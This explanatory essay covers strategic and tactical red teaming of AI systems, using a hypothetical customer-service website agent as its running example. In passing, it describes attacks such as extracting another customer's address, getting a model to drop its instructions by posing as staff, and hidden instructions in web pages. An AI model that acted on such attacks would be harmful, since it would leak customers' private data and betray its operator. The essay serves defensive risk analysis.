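# Strategic and Tactical Red Teaming of AI Systems: How Organisational Risk Analysis Can Direct Technical Tests

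## What strategic and tactical red teaming mean

Red teaming means appointing people to find out how a plan or system could fail before it does. The term comes from military planning and spread to computer security, then to AI development. It has two senses. *Strategic red teaming* is a structured challenge to the assumptions, purpose and plan behind a project, to find what could go wrong for the organisation and the people the project affects. *Tactical red teaming* is adversarial investigation of a particular system, including the software around the model, to learn whether a specified failure can occur.

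*Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, a four-part series of blog posts by Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, describes a company whose customer-service department wants an AI agent on the company website to answer routine questions. The strategic exercise is a discussion that needs no computer and takes place before anyone has built anything. Someone from finance asks why the company should spend the money on this and not on another product. A lawyer asks why it should risk having an agent that gives customers wrong information. A security engineer asks why the company wants to add the agent to its systems at all. The discussion might raise a worry that the agent will give a visitor private information about the company or its customers, and that the company's reputation will suffer.

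The tactical team tries to make that one worry happen. Its members question the model and probe the software around it to see whether they can extract private information. If they can, they work with the people responsible for the model's security to fix the leak.

Before they start, testers need a *threat model*, which states who might cause the harm, with what access and means, against what target, and for what purpose. One threat model for the website agent is a visitor without an account who can use only the chat window and wants another customer's address. Another is a disgruntled employee who can edit the help pages that the agent draws its answers from. Testers would need to try quite different attacks for each, even though the same address could leak in both cases.

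The *blue team* is the people who build or defend the system under test. Normally, neither they nor the testers should make the final decision on the result. Pendleton and colleagues write that the organisation wants its risk removed or reduced to "an acceptable level", but that phrase doesn't specify who accepts the risk. The *risk owner* is the person or body with authority to accept a risk, pay to reduce it, or stop the project. For the website agent, this might be the executive in charge of customer service.

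### From war games to language models

Histories of red teaming tend to begin in Prussia, where the army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a war game that officers played with blocks on a map, in the early nineteenth century. Pendleton and colleagues date the adoption to 1812 and credit the game to a Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son. Those details look shaky, since Georg Leopold was a baron and the lieutenant was his son, who turned eighteen in 1812 and developed the version that came into wide use for training. Pendleton and colleagues also trace the use of red and blue to this game, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy.

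*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), drawing on earlier histories, dates the formal use of the term "red team" in the US military to as early as the 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)* (2021) traces red teaming back to 1587, when Pope Sixtus V assigned a devil's advocate to the case for beatifying Lawrence Justinian. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the practice of appointing an opponent is much older than its Cold War name.

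Israel has the clearest early example of strategic red teaming, though nobody there called it a red team. After Israeli analysts failed to expect the attack that began the Yom Kippur War of 1973, military intelligence set up a small review unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite appears to be so. Its officers argue against the prevailing assessment; they do not attempt break-ins or play the enemy in war games. Its head reports directly to the chief of military intelligence, not to the head of the research department, whose conclusions the unit disputes. Popular accounts, and the film *World War Z*, turn this into a "tenth man" rule, under which the tenth person must dissent whenever the other nine agree, but Pendleton and colleagues regard that version as partly fiction.

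The US Army called that sort of work "red teaming". Its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which many people called Red Team University, taught officers and some civilians to challenge plans. UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* opens with a planning meeting in which people with similar training and experience draft the plan they think their leader wants. Everyone accepts the plan, and it fails. Perhaps the most junior person in the room knew of a problem but was afraid to contradict a superior. To prevent such failures, UFMCS taught self-awareness, resistance to groupthink, empathy for other cultures, and applied critical thinking. It called this approach "a form of risk management for the human brain". The handbook contains nearly fifty exercises for practising these skills, including the premortem, in which a group assumes that a plan has already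 failed and each member writes down why, and the Five Whys, in which people keep asking "why" until they reach a root cause.

Sources disagree about when the school opened and closed, and about why it was founded. Pendleton and colleagues give 2004 as the founding year, the school's own handbook gives 2005, and the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. These dates may refer to different events. Richmeier (2006), in *Army pilot program graduates students*, reported the graduation of the first red team leader's course in May of that year, which could be where the 2006 date comes from. Pendleton and colleagues say the school closed in 2020, while Brian McDermott, a former red team director at Marine Corps University, gives October 2021 in *Red-Teaming in Military Education*, an Air University podcast episode. Coffee or Die Magazine reported the Army's decision to withdraw the school's $2.5 million budget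 in the programme's sixteenth year, counting from 2004. So the Army probably made the decision in 2020 and closed the school a year later. The magazine traces the school's founding to a Pentagon review which found that groupthink had slowed American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. Pendleton and colleagues attribute it to the failures before September 11 in one sentence and to failures in Iraq in another.

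Meanwhile, the security profession had developed its own kind of red team. By the same account, the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators in the 1980s to play the attacker against classified systems and report weaknesses that needed repair. Most engineers know this kind of red team, which breaks into a network or a building as a real intruder would while a blue team tries to stop it. AI developers borrowed the term from security. It became widely known in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave.

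### Purposes and objects

Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, proposed a paper on red teaming to Brian Pendleton, founding director of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Gupta died before they finished it, and Pendleton brought in Subhabrata Majumdar, co-founder of the AI company Vijil, to complete the work. It appeared as the blog series and as the conference paper *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

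They criticise AI companies for mostly testing models that are already built. By then, someone has decided that the problem needs AI, what data to use and what the system may access, and testing the model's replies doesn't revisit those decisions. They want people from every part of an organisation to question the project from the start, and they want those people's concerns to direct the technical tests.

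Two pairs of terms are easy to confuse. The final post of the series uses "strategic" and "tactical" to describe the purpose of red teaming, which is either to question a plan or to find out whether a particular failure can happen. The paper and the third post use "macro-level" and "micro-level" to describe what is being examined, either the whole system over its life or the model inside it. Either purpose can apply at either level, as some questions about the website agent show.

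| | Whole system over its life (macro) | Model inside it (micro) |
|---|---|---|
| **Question the plan (strategic)** | Should the company put an agent on its public site at all, and who answers for a wrong reply? | Should the company rent a model whose training data it cannot inspect? |
| **Find out whether a failure can occur (tactical)** | Can a visitor extract another customer's address through the agent's link to the customer database? | Does the model abandon its instructions when a visitor claims to be a member of staff? |

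Pendleton and colleagues don't keep the pairs of terms entirely separate. The recap at the start of their final post mentions "tactical-level red teaming of models", which they had called micro-level one post earlier. Further down, though, the tactical team's job is to test both the model and the system built around it. The wider reading is better. If the website agent gives away a customer's address, the address most likely came from a database that the developers connected to the model, and a team that tested only the model would miss the leak.

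Majumdar and colleagues divide macro-level red teaming into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and makes the sponsors write down what the system must never do. At the design stage, it asks how the agent will signal uncertainty and how customers might come to rely on it too much. For data, the team checks who is missing from the records and whether an outsider could add false ones. During development, it checks whether an attacker could have tampered with third-party code. At deployment, it checks that a failed update would leave part of the service running. During maintenance, the team looks for answers that slowly get worse and for staff who stop reading alerts because most of them are false. At retirement, it checks whether old backups still hold customers' conversations.

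The first of these stages is strategic but the check on a failed update is tactical, so "macro" doesn't mean the same as "strategic" either.

For the micro level, the paper relies on an interview study by Nanna Inie and colleagues, who sorted the ways people attack language models into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Red teaming at this level aims to find the limits of what a model can do, produce unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and discover the model's inherent risks before deployment.

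Majumdar and colleagues add a third level, "meta-level red teaming", which coordinates the other two and looks for risks that arise only when technical components, organisations and their surroundings interact. Their six recommendations for this level are to think in terms of whole systems, pair red teaming with ordinary testing, share flaw reports across the industry, pass findings both ways between the macro and micro levels, build threat models for emergent risks, and watch for behavioural drift.

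The paper proposes this scheme but describes no organisation that has worked through its seven stages, and it doesn't compare projects that used the scheme with projects that didn't. It also acknowledges that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends heavily on its social setting.

Pendleton and colleagues' history of red teaming is weaker than their scheme. They say that cybersecurity, and then AI, "co-opted" red teaming from an older exercise in strategic thinking, but their own dates don't support this, at least for the word. Cold War red teams simulated an enemy, and the National Security Agency's red teams were attacking computer systems about twenty years before the Army's school opened. The school is therefore more likely to have borrowed the word for a new purpose. Still, officers in a war game play the enemy in order to test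 a plan, so both senses could descend from that practice. The case for questioning a project before building it doesn't depend on who used the word first.

### The quarrel over the word

Many security practitioners would not consider a premortem to be red teaming. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, defines red teaming as emulating known adversary behaviour against an organisation's actual defences. By that definition, a discussion among finance, legal and security staff isn't red teaming, even if it is useful.

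Much of what AI companies do might not qualify either. After the DEF CON event, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that participants had mostly typed prompts, which some experts liken more to stress-testing software than to emulating an attack. An attacker could steal the model, poison its training data or extract private records through a plugin without writing a clever prompt. CSET also pointed out that a focus on prompts excludes AI systems that don't take language as input.

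Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how AI red teaming is done in practice. They examined six published exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, along with the research literature and public comments to a US standards agency. They found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. One exercise focused on national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early rounds to choose the subjects of later ones. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the bad behaviour that testers had found. The term "threat model" has also become less precise. Feffer and colleagues use it to mean simply the risks under evaluation, with no attacker specified, and by their count broad threat models were more common than specific ones. Broad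 targets were meant to encourage variety, but some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce.

They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They based this on what companies chose to disclose about models from 2023 or earlier, so it describes the field's early years and is not evidence of how companies test now.

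Zenko's *Red Team*, a book on the practice in government and business, instead divides red teaming into three types: simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. Vulnerability probes are close to tactical red teaming. Zenko's example is the US aviation regulator's team that covertly tested airport security before the September 11 attacks. Alternative analysis is close to strategic red teaming, as in the CIA's Red Cell, which the agency's director formed days after the attacks to tell him things that others did not. Simulations don't fit neatly into either category, because a war game can test a plan and an opponent's likely moves at once. An earlier text of the Army handbook, which OODA Loop reproduces, states that views vary on what a red team should do.

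Red teaming still has no single agreed meaning. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a working definition of AI red teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developers' cooperation. This is nearly word for word the definition in a 2023 US executive order. Majumdar and colleagues argue against this definition, so their use of it is fairly good evidence that it is still standard in the field. The broad sense is still used in defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes people rigorously challenging an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions, and it recommends the practice to civilians too. In an August 2026 article for The Forge, an Australian defence site, Garri Hendell presents both the cybersecurity definition and the Army's "alternate analysis" as current.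 He also records that the US Army removed the designated red team posts from its divisions in September 2025, so the strategic sense has been declining in the institution that did most to spread it.

In AI, "red teaming" without an adjective nearly always means tactical red teaming, and often only the part that concerns the model. Suppose a company buys a model for its website agent and reads that the supplier has red-teamed it. The company does not know from this whether anyone questioned putting an agent on the website.

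## How a strategic exercise finds risks

When the leader of a meeting asks for comments on a plan, often nobody offers any. Patty McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the US research organisation MITRE, describes a class that the psychologist Gary Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events, but she explained them away and kept quiet.

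Klein argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their reservations during planning. Pendleton and colleagues pick two exercises from the Army's handbook, the premortem and the Five Whys. Both give people a task they can't complete if they stay quiet.

### The premortem

The group first reviews the whole plan. For the website agent, the plan covers which questions it will answer, what it will read to answer them, who will maintain it and what it will cost. The leader then announces that the project has failed badly, and everyone has to explain why. Because the group takes the failure as given, nobody can argue that the project will succeed, and explaining the failure isn't disloyal to the plan.

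Each member then works alone, writing down how the system failed, why it failed and how the failure affected the organisation. Klein asks especially for reasons that people would normally leave out because of politeness or office politics. Members write before they talk because, if the head of customer service speaks first and blames the supplier, the junior people in the room may decide that the supplier was their answer too. TruThinking's *Introduction to Red Team Thinking* (2023), a workbook from a company that sells training in these methods, calls the same sequence "Think/Write/Share".

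The members then share what they wrote. *The premortem*, by Collins, summarises Klein's version, in which the project manager reads out one reason, then the next person reads out one, and they keep going round until someone has recorded every reason. A person with two reasons therefore gets heard as early as a person with ten. It also helps that the manager goes first, because a manager who has just criticised the project can't easily punish a colleague for doing the same.

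In Pendleton and colleagues' exercise, if several people wrote down nearly the same idea, the group marks it for longer discussion later. If only one person wrote it down, the others compare it with their own experience and say what they think. They then consider what the proposer knows that they don't before the group decides how much the idea matters.

The extra care given to ideas that only one person raises is probably the most valuable part of the procedure. Five people may write "the agent makes things up" because they all read the same news story. Perhaps only the database administrator knows that the table of recent orders also contains home addresses. A simple vote would put the risk from the news story at the top and drop the one about addresses.

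At the end, the group ranks the problems and possible improvements. Pendleton and colleagues give no scale for the ranking, so a company would have to choose its own, such as one based on how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do.

Klein offers two examples from practice, which Collins retells. One concerned software to help military staff plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers, it turned out, knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and the project succeeded. In the other, a research team realised that it wouldn't have time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in the ninety-minute kickoff meeting.

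In both cases somebody in the room already knew the relevant fact. A premortem is good at drawing out what participants already know, but it is also limited to that knowledge. TruThinking's workbook quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can draw up a list of things that would never occur to him. If no one planning the website agent has heard that a language model may follow instructions hidden in a web page it reads, the group won't list that risk, however long it spends imagining failures.

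The most enthusiastic testimony for premortems comes from people who used them on American defence plans. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) write for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that Miller led an outside red team which reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. They say that in about two dozen reviews, the team and the plans' sponsors always learned something from the premortem. Learning something is weak evidence of the exercise's value, and Miller was judging his own team's work. They also warn that news of a premortem may leak to the press or to Congress and undermine support for the plan. Some participants may use the premortem to weaken the plan, or prolong the exercise in a futile attempt to remove every risk.

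Because of these dangers, Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A company might also be tempted to keep no record, since a list of harms it foresaw could look terrible in a lawsuit. But that doesn't suit an organisation that wants technical testers to follow up its worries, because the testers would have nothing to work from.

### The Five Whys

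Toyota developed the Five Whys to trace a fault to its root cause. Pendleton and colleagues use it before any fault occurs, to find out what a plan is for. One person states the plan, and the others take turns asking why. Each should ask five times from the standpoint of their own job, so one person each from finance, legal and security would ask fifteen questions in total.

Pendleton and colleagues give only the opening question from each person. To see what the other questions are for, suppose the security engineer asks all five:

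1. Why do we want to add an agent to our systems? Because the support staff spend most of their day on the same few questions.
2. Why don't the help pages deal with those? Because most customers ask about their own orders.
3. Why does that call for an agent? Because an agent can look up the order in the customer database and explain the delay.
4. Why does it need access to the whole database? Because the existing connection opens every table, and nobody has budgeted for a narrower one.
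5. Why would it show visitors only their own records? Because its instructions will tell it to.

The first answer could appear in any business case. By the fifth, the group has learned that customers' privacy depends on a language model following its instructions. This dependency is not in the plan, and the sponsor may not have noticed it.

The lawyer's questions might instead reveal that no employee will read the agent's answers before customers act on them. Pendleton and colleagues also allow "who" and "what" where "why" doesn't fit, and "who will correct a wrong answer?" would be a better question for this lawyer than another "why".

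A chain of questions like this follows a single path. If the sponsor had answered the second question differently, for instance by saying that the help pages are out of date, the engineer might never have reached the database. The answers are also less reliable than they would be in a factory, where an engineer who asks why a machine stopped can inspect it. Before anyone has built the agent, many of the answers are guesses about what it will do. Having several people ask questions from different standpoints explores more paths but does little to make the answers more reliable.

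After both exercises, the company might have this list of concerns:

- The agent reveals private information about the company or its customers to a visitor.
- The agent gives a customer wrong information, for example about a refund, and the company has to honour it or lose the customer's trust.
- An attacker uses the agent's connection to the company's systems to reach data or functions that no visitor should have.
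- The agent costs more than it saves, because staff spend their time correcting it.

Pendleton and colleagues explicitly state the worry about private information. The other three worries follow from the opening questions of the lawyer, the security engineer and the finance representative. The worry about cost calls for a trial period and a spreadsheet, since no attack on the agent would settle it.

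### Grading what the plan assumes

In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes that company boards start by listing what must be true for a plan to succeed, rather than how it could fail. He argues that an ordinary risk register, which lists a company's known risks and how it controls them, takes the plan for granted. Managers ask whether each risk has a control, but rarely whether the claims that justified the project were good enough to rely on.

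Janssen thinks AI makes this worse in five ways. An AI system can apply one bad assumption to thousands of transactions. Its reasoning is harder to audit than a person's. It can leave a company dependent on an outside supplier, bring legal duties that the company doesn't understand, and blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. His model, published in July 2026, has six components:

- *Mission-alignment testing* asks whether the AI serves the organisation's purpose, or whether the organisation wants it mainly in order to look up to date.
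- *Assumption mapping* goes through the business case, forecasts and supplier's claims and turns them into a register of assumptions, each with an observable condition that would prove it false.
- *Dependency stress testing* works through the failure of one supplier, or of several at once, and checks whether the organisation could leave and recover.
- *Economic-fragility testing* makes the forecasts of benefits, costs and take-up worse until the project no longer breaks even, and identifies the commitments that the organisation couldn't reverse.
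- *Regulatory-exposure simulation* checks whether the organisation knows its legal duties and has an owner, evidence and a date for each.
- *Accountability-boundary testing* traces who can explain, override, approve and repair what the system does.

The reviewers then give the evidence for each assumption one of six grades. The table below uses the assumption, implicit in the security engineer's fifth answer, that a visitor can get only his or her own records out of the agent. The middle column gives invented evidence that would fit each grade, and the right-hand column gives the consequence that Janssen attaches to that grade.

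| Grade | Evidence about the website agent | What it means for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current access settings limit each session to one customer's records | Defensible unless something contradicts it |
| Tested | Independent reviewers tried to get other customers' records during a pilot and failed | A stronger basis for approval |
| Inferred | A sister company runs a similar agent and knows of no leak | The board should note the uncertainty explicitly |
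| Asserted | The supplier's brochure calls the agent secure | Not good enough to support a decision |
| Contradicted | A tester obtained another customer's address | Redesign, reject or explicitly accept the risk |
| Unknown | The supplier won't disclose how it stores conversations | The gap is itself a finding |

At the planning stage the company probably has only the brochure, so the grade would be "asserted". The entry in the register would also list what depends on the assumption (the launch), the evidence (the brochure) and the condition that would prove it false (a visitor obtains another customer's address). It would also name an owner, whom Janssen makes accountable for the evidence as well as for delivering the project. The entry is useful to a technical team because it already describes what a failure would look like, and a test could change the grade to "tested" or "contradicted".

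The scale is not fully worked out. Janssen lists "documented" above "tested" but says that "tested" gives the stronger basis for approval, so the grades don't run from best to worst. His description of assumption mapping uses only four of the six grades. "Tested" also covers both a week of determined attacks and an afternoon of mild questioning, which a board should view very differently. He does warn readers not to mistake a grade for a probability of success.

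The larger problem is that the model is one person's untested design. Janssen, who published it as a working paper of his organisation, Apparens, says plainly that nobody has yet tested it across organisations, and that researchers need to compare it with premortems, audits and ordinary risk reviews. He suggests four ways to start:

- apply it to AI projects that have already failed and see whether it would have exposed the assumptions that sank them;
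- give some boards the red team's findings in a simulated decision and withhold them from others;
- have independent reviewers grade the same assumptions and measure how often they agree;
- run it on a live decision and see whether anything changes.

Measuring agreement between reviewers would take the least effort of these and should probably come first. If two competent reviewers grade the same brochure differently, the grade the board sees depends on who reviewed it.

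It is also unclear whether the website agent would qualify for a full review. Janssen wants to reserve full reviews for major commitments, not routine, low-risk automation, and customer service would almost certainly put its agent in the second group. But he also counts dependence on an outside AI provider as a reason for a full review, and a company that rents its model depends on one. His rules for keeping the reviewers independent of the project's sponsor would add to the expense. A small company could use the register and the grades without adopting the rest of the process.

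### More reasons, less confidence, real risks

Pendleton and colleagues cite the Army's handbooks, rather than experiments, for the premortem and the Five Whys. Psychologists have studied the premortem, but Collins calls the academic literature thin, and the studies measure different things. A premortem might lead people to list more reasons for failure, become less confident in the plan, or correctly identify problems that would have occurred. Organisations mostly want the last of these, which is by far the hardest to measure.

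The best-known figure in the field concerns the number of reasons people list. According to Klein, 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened raises people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes by 30%. People often repeat this as a finding that premortems uncover 30% more risks.

Collins went back to the 1989 study and described it differently. Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. Those who treated it as certain produced about 30% more reasons. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support the word "correctly". It was also a study of how people explain events, and Klein later based the premortem on the idea. The study gives some support to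 one part of the method, pretending that an event is certain, but can't show how well a premortem finds risks.

A long list of risks doesn't necessarily change the plan either. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, who were each spending a year making a video game. Early in the year, each team rated its design, did a premortem and revised its plan. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels and branching storylines, yet few teams simplified their designs. All ten teams did the premortem, so the study can't show what they would have thought of without it.

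The evidence on confidence is better. Collins reports a 2010 experiment in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. Students in the premortem group, who imagined that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

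*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), a conference poster, reports a similar drop in confidence with a plan closer to computing. In the study, 53 students imagined an email from their university's IT department that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from those who did the unrelated task, and they became less confident. The reported effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations.

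In another experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues compared doing the premortem alone with doing it in groups. They had expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. (The two statistics they give are inconsistent, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither would be significant.) They concluded that working in a group did no harm, but with so few students, the experiment may have been too small to detect any. They also wrote that the technique improved idea generation, although the results they reported were ratings of confidence and understanding.

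Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. They often are, which is why psychologists recommend premortems, but the exercise could make a group just as nervous about a sound plan. The recovery in the 2010 study also matters for AI projects. The group planning the website agent might think of a leak, decide to forbid it in the agent's instructions, and feel much better before anyone has checked whether the instruction works.

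The poster *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that imagining a bad result made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Across three pre-registered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Imagining a bad result did reduce overconfidence, especially in comparison with imagining a good one, but the groups didn't differ in whether they then did anything to improve their results.

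Something similar could happen in a company. Customer service might write that hackers attacked the agent or that the supplier's model got worse, but not that the department gave the agent access to everything because that was quicker. Gandhi's participants, however, were individuals predicting their own results. In a mixed group, the security engineer may be willing to supply the reason that customer service left out. That seems a decent argument for inviting other departments, but these studies didn't test it.

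The best evidence that premortems find real risks comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, which Collins describes in detail. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

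A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The plan came from a historical case in which serious problems occurred that the planners had missed, so the panel could also check whether any team had found them. Premortem teams found more high-quality risks, suggested more effective changes, and were better at finding these missed problems. In a dissertation on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

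This is much closer to what an organisation wants to know than a count of reasons or a rating of confidence. The task also matches the website agent fairly well, since both plans add a new component to an old system. But the study used a single scenario, and its 101 participants formed only about twenty teams. They were also experienced in this kind of work, whereas a company putting its first AI agent on its website may have nobody with comparable experience of how such agents fail.

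Evidence from real projects is more favourable to premortems, but weaker. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the technique. But the reviewers were practitioners assessing their own industry's method, and they looked at teams that had chosen to use it. None of the experiments or reviews above concerned an AI project; the closest examples are the video games and the password email.

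### Real dissenters and assigned ones

Some organisations appoint a critic instead of asking everyone to imagine failure. The Israeli review unit has the permanent job of arguing against the prevailing assessment. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career studying whether an appointed critic works as well as a person who really disagrees.

One of her experiments, probably an early one, appears in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others read the same arguments, word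 for word, but knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated participants' own thoughts from those that repeated other people's.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with real dissenters, in which the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. That is worse than having no advocate, because the group comes away believing that it has considered the other side. Participants in the earlier study had been unsure what the advocate really believed, so the 2001 experiment compared groups who knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, groups who knew that the advocate privately disagreed, and groups who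 didn't know. The researchers also counted and judged the solutions that people proposed, which is closer to a useful outcome than counting thoughts. The real dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenger can free others to speak, even when the challenger is wrong.

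Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticises the plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group also argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to make their plans. Because both methods are role-playing, this result doesn't contradict Nemeth's finding that sincere disagreement works better than role-playing.

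The premortem falls between the two. It gives people with real worries, like McDermott with her doubts about the agenda, an excuse to voice them, but it also makes people without worries produce some. McDermott recalls that in her first premortem, some twenty years earlier, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. Once written on the whiteboard, a reason invented under that pressure looks the same as a sincere one. It would be sensible for the group to ask which reasons its members actually believe, though none of these researchers tested this.

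### What intelligence agencies learned

American intelligence agencies have used exercises like this for longer, and on a larger scale, than most companies. They call them structured analytic techniques, and promoted them heavily after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) looked for evidence that the techniques improve analysis. They conducted interviews at several agencies in 2014 and concluded that none of the agencies routinely measured this.

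The few known earlier experiments on these techniques gave mixed results. Of two experiments that a military intelligence college published in 2000, one found that a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved accuracy, and the other found little effect. In a 2004 experiment, listing rival explanations and looking for evidence against each reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the techniques reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. This is reasonable, and it applies to premortems too, because a group that vividly imagines a leak learns that one is conceivable but very little about how likely it is.

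Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already favoured. These studies may include Nemeth's own, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of her findings.

They then ran a pilot review of finished intelligence papers. Six of 29 CIA assessments explicitly used a structured technique, as did four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and eight of 20 in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Many analysts thought the techniques took too long, but advocates said the techniques save time later in editing.

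Two of the papers resemble exercises a company might use. One, from the Council, assumed that a bad event had happened and explored what could have caused it, much as a premortem does. The reviewers thought it gave strong warning, and noted that it didn't estimate how likely the event was. The other, from the CIA, resembled Janssen's register. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely held judgement, weighed the evidence for and against each, noted what they didn't know, and worked out what would follow if an assumption were wrong. The reviewers thought the analysis was effective, though more useful to specialists than to a senior official who wanted a single answer.

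The papers that used a technique covered a wider range of outcomes than those that didn't. But the sample was small, the reviewers relied on their own judgement of quality, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible outcomes. Some papers without any technique were excellent. Artner and colleagues also warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once analysts use them only to meet a requirement.

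Their review could show that analysts had considered more possibilities, but not whether those were the right ones. An agency might have to wait years for events in a foreign country to show that. The company with the website agent can test at least some of its concerns more easily, by building a trial version and trying to get a customer's address out of it.

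## Why organisational risk should choose the tests, and where that fails

Testers could put any number of other questions to that trial version, and the company has to choose which ones to pay for. Pendleton and colleagues want the concerns from the strategic exercise to decide. They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. There are far more possible tests than any organisation can afford.
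2. The same flaw in a model does different harm in different deployments.
3. Technical staff, working alone, don't know which harms matter most.
4. So the concerns that people raise at the higher level should decide which tests come first.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion also depends on a strategic exercise being a good way to find out which harms matter. There is little evidence of that apart from the torpedo experiment.

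### More tests than anyone can run

Suppose the company wanted to try each of the 35 attack techniques listed in *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) for 50 kinds of harm, in four languages, while posing as five kinds of visitor. That makes 35,000 combinations. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt per combination isn't enough. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. At that rate, testing the website agent would take 1.75 million conversations.

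Software can hold conversations on that scale. Microsoft's team built a free tool, PyRIT, that varies prompts, runs known attacks and scores the replies. But people still have to give the tool an objective and judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed an organiser of red-teaming competitions who had collected more than two million chats in one competition and couldn't hire enough people to read them.

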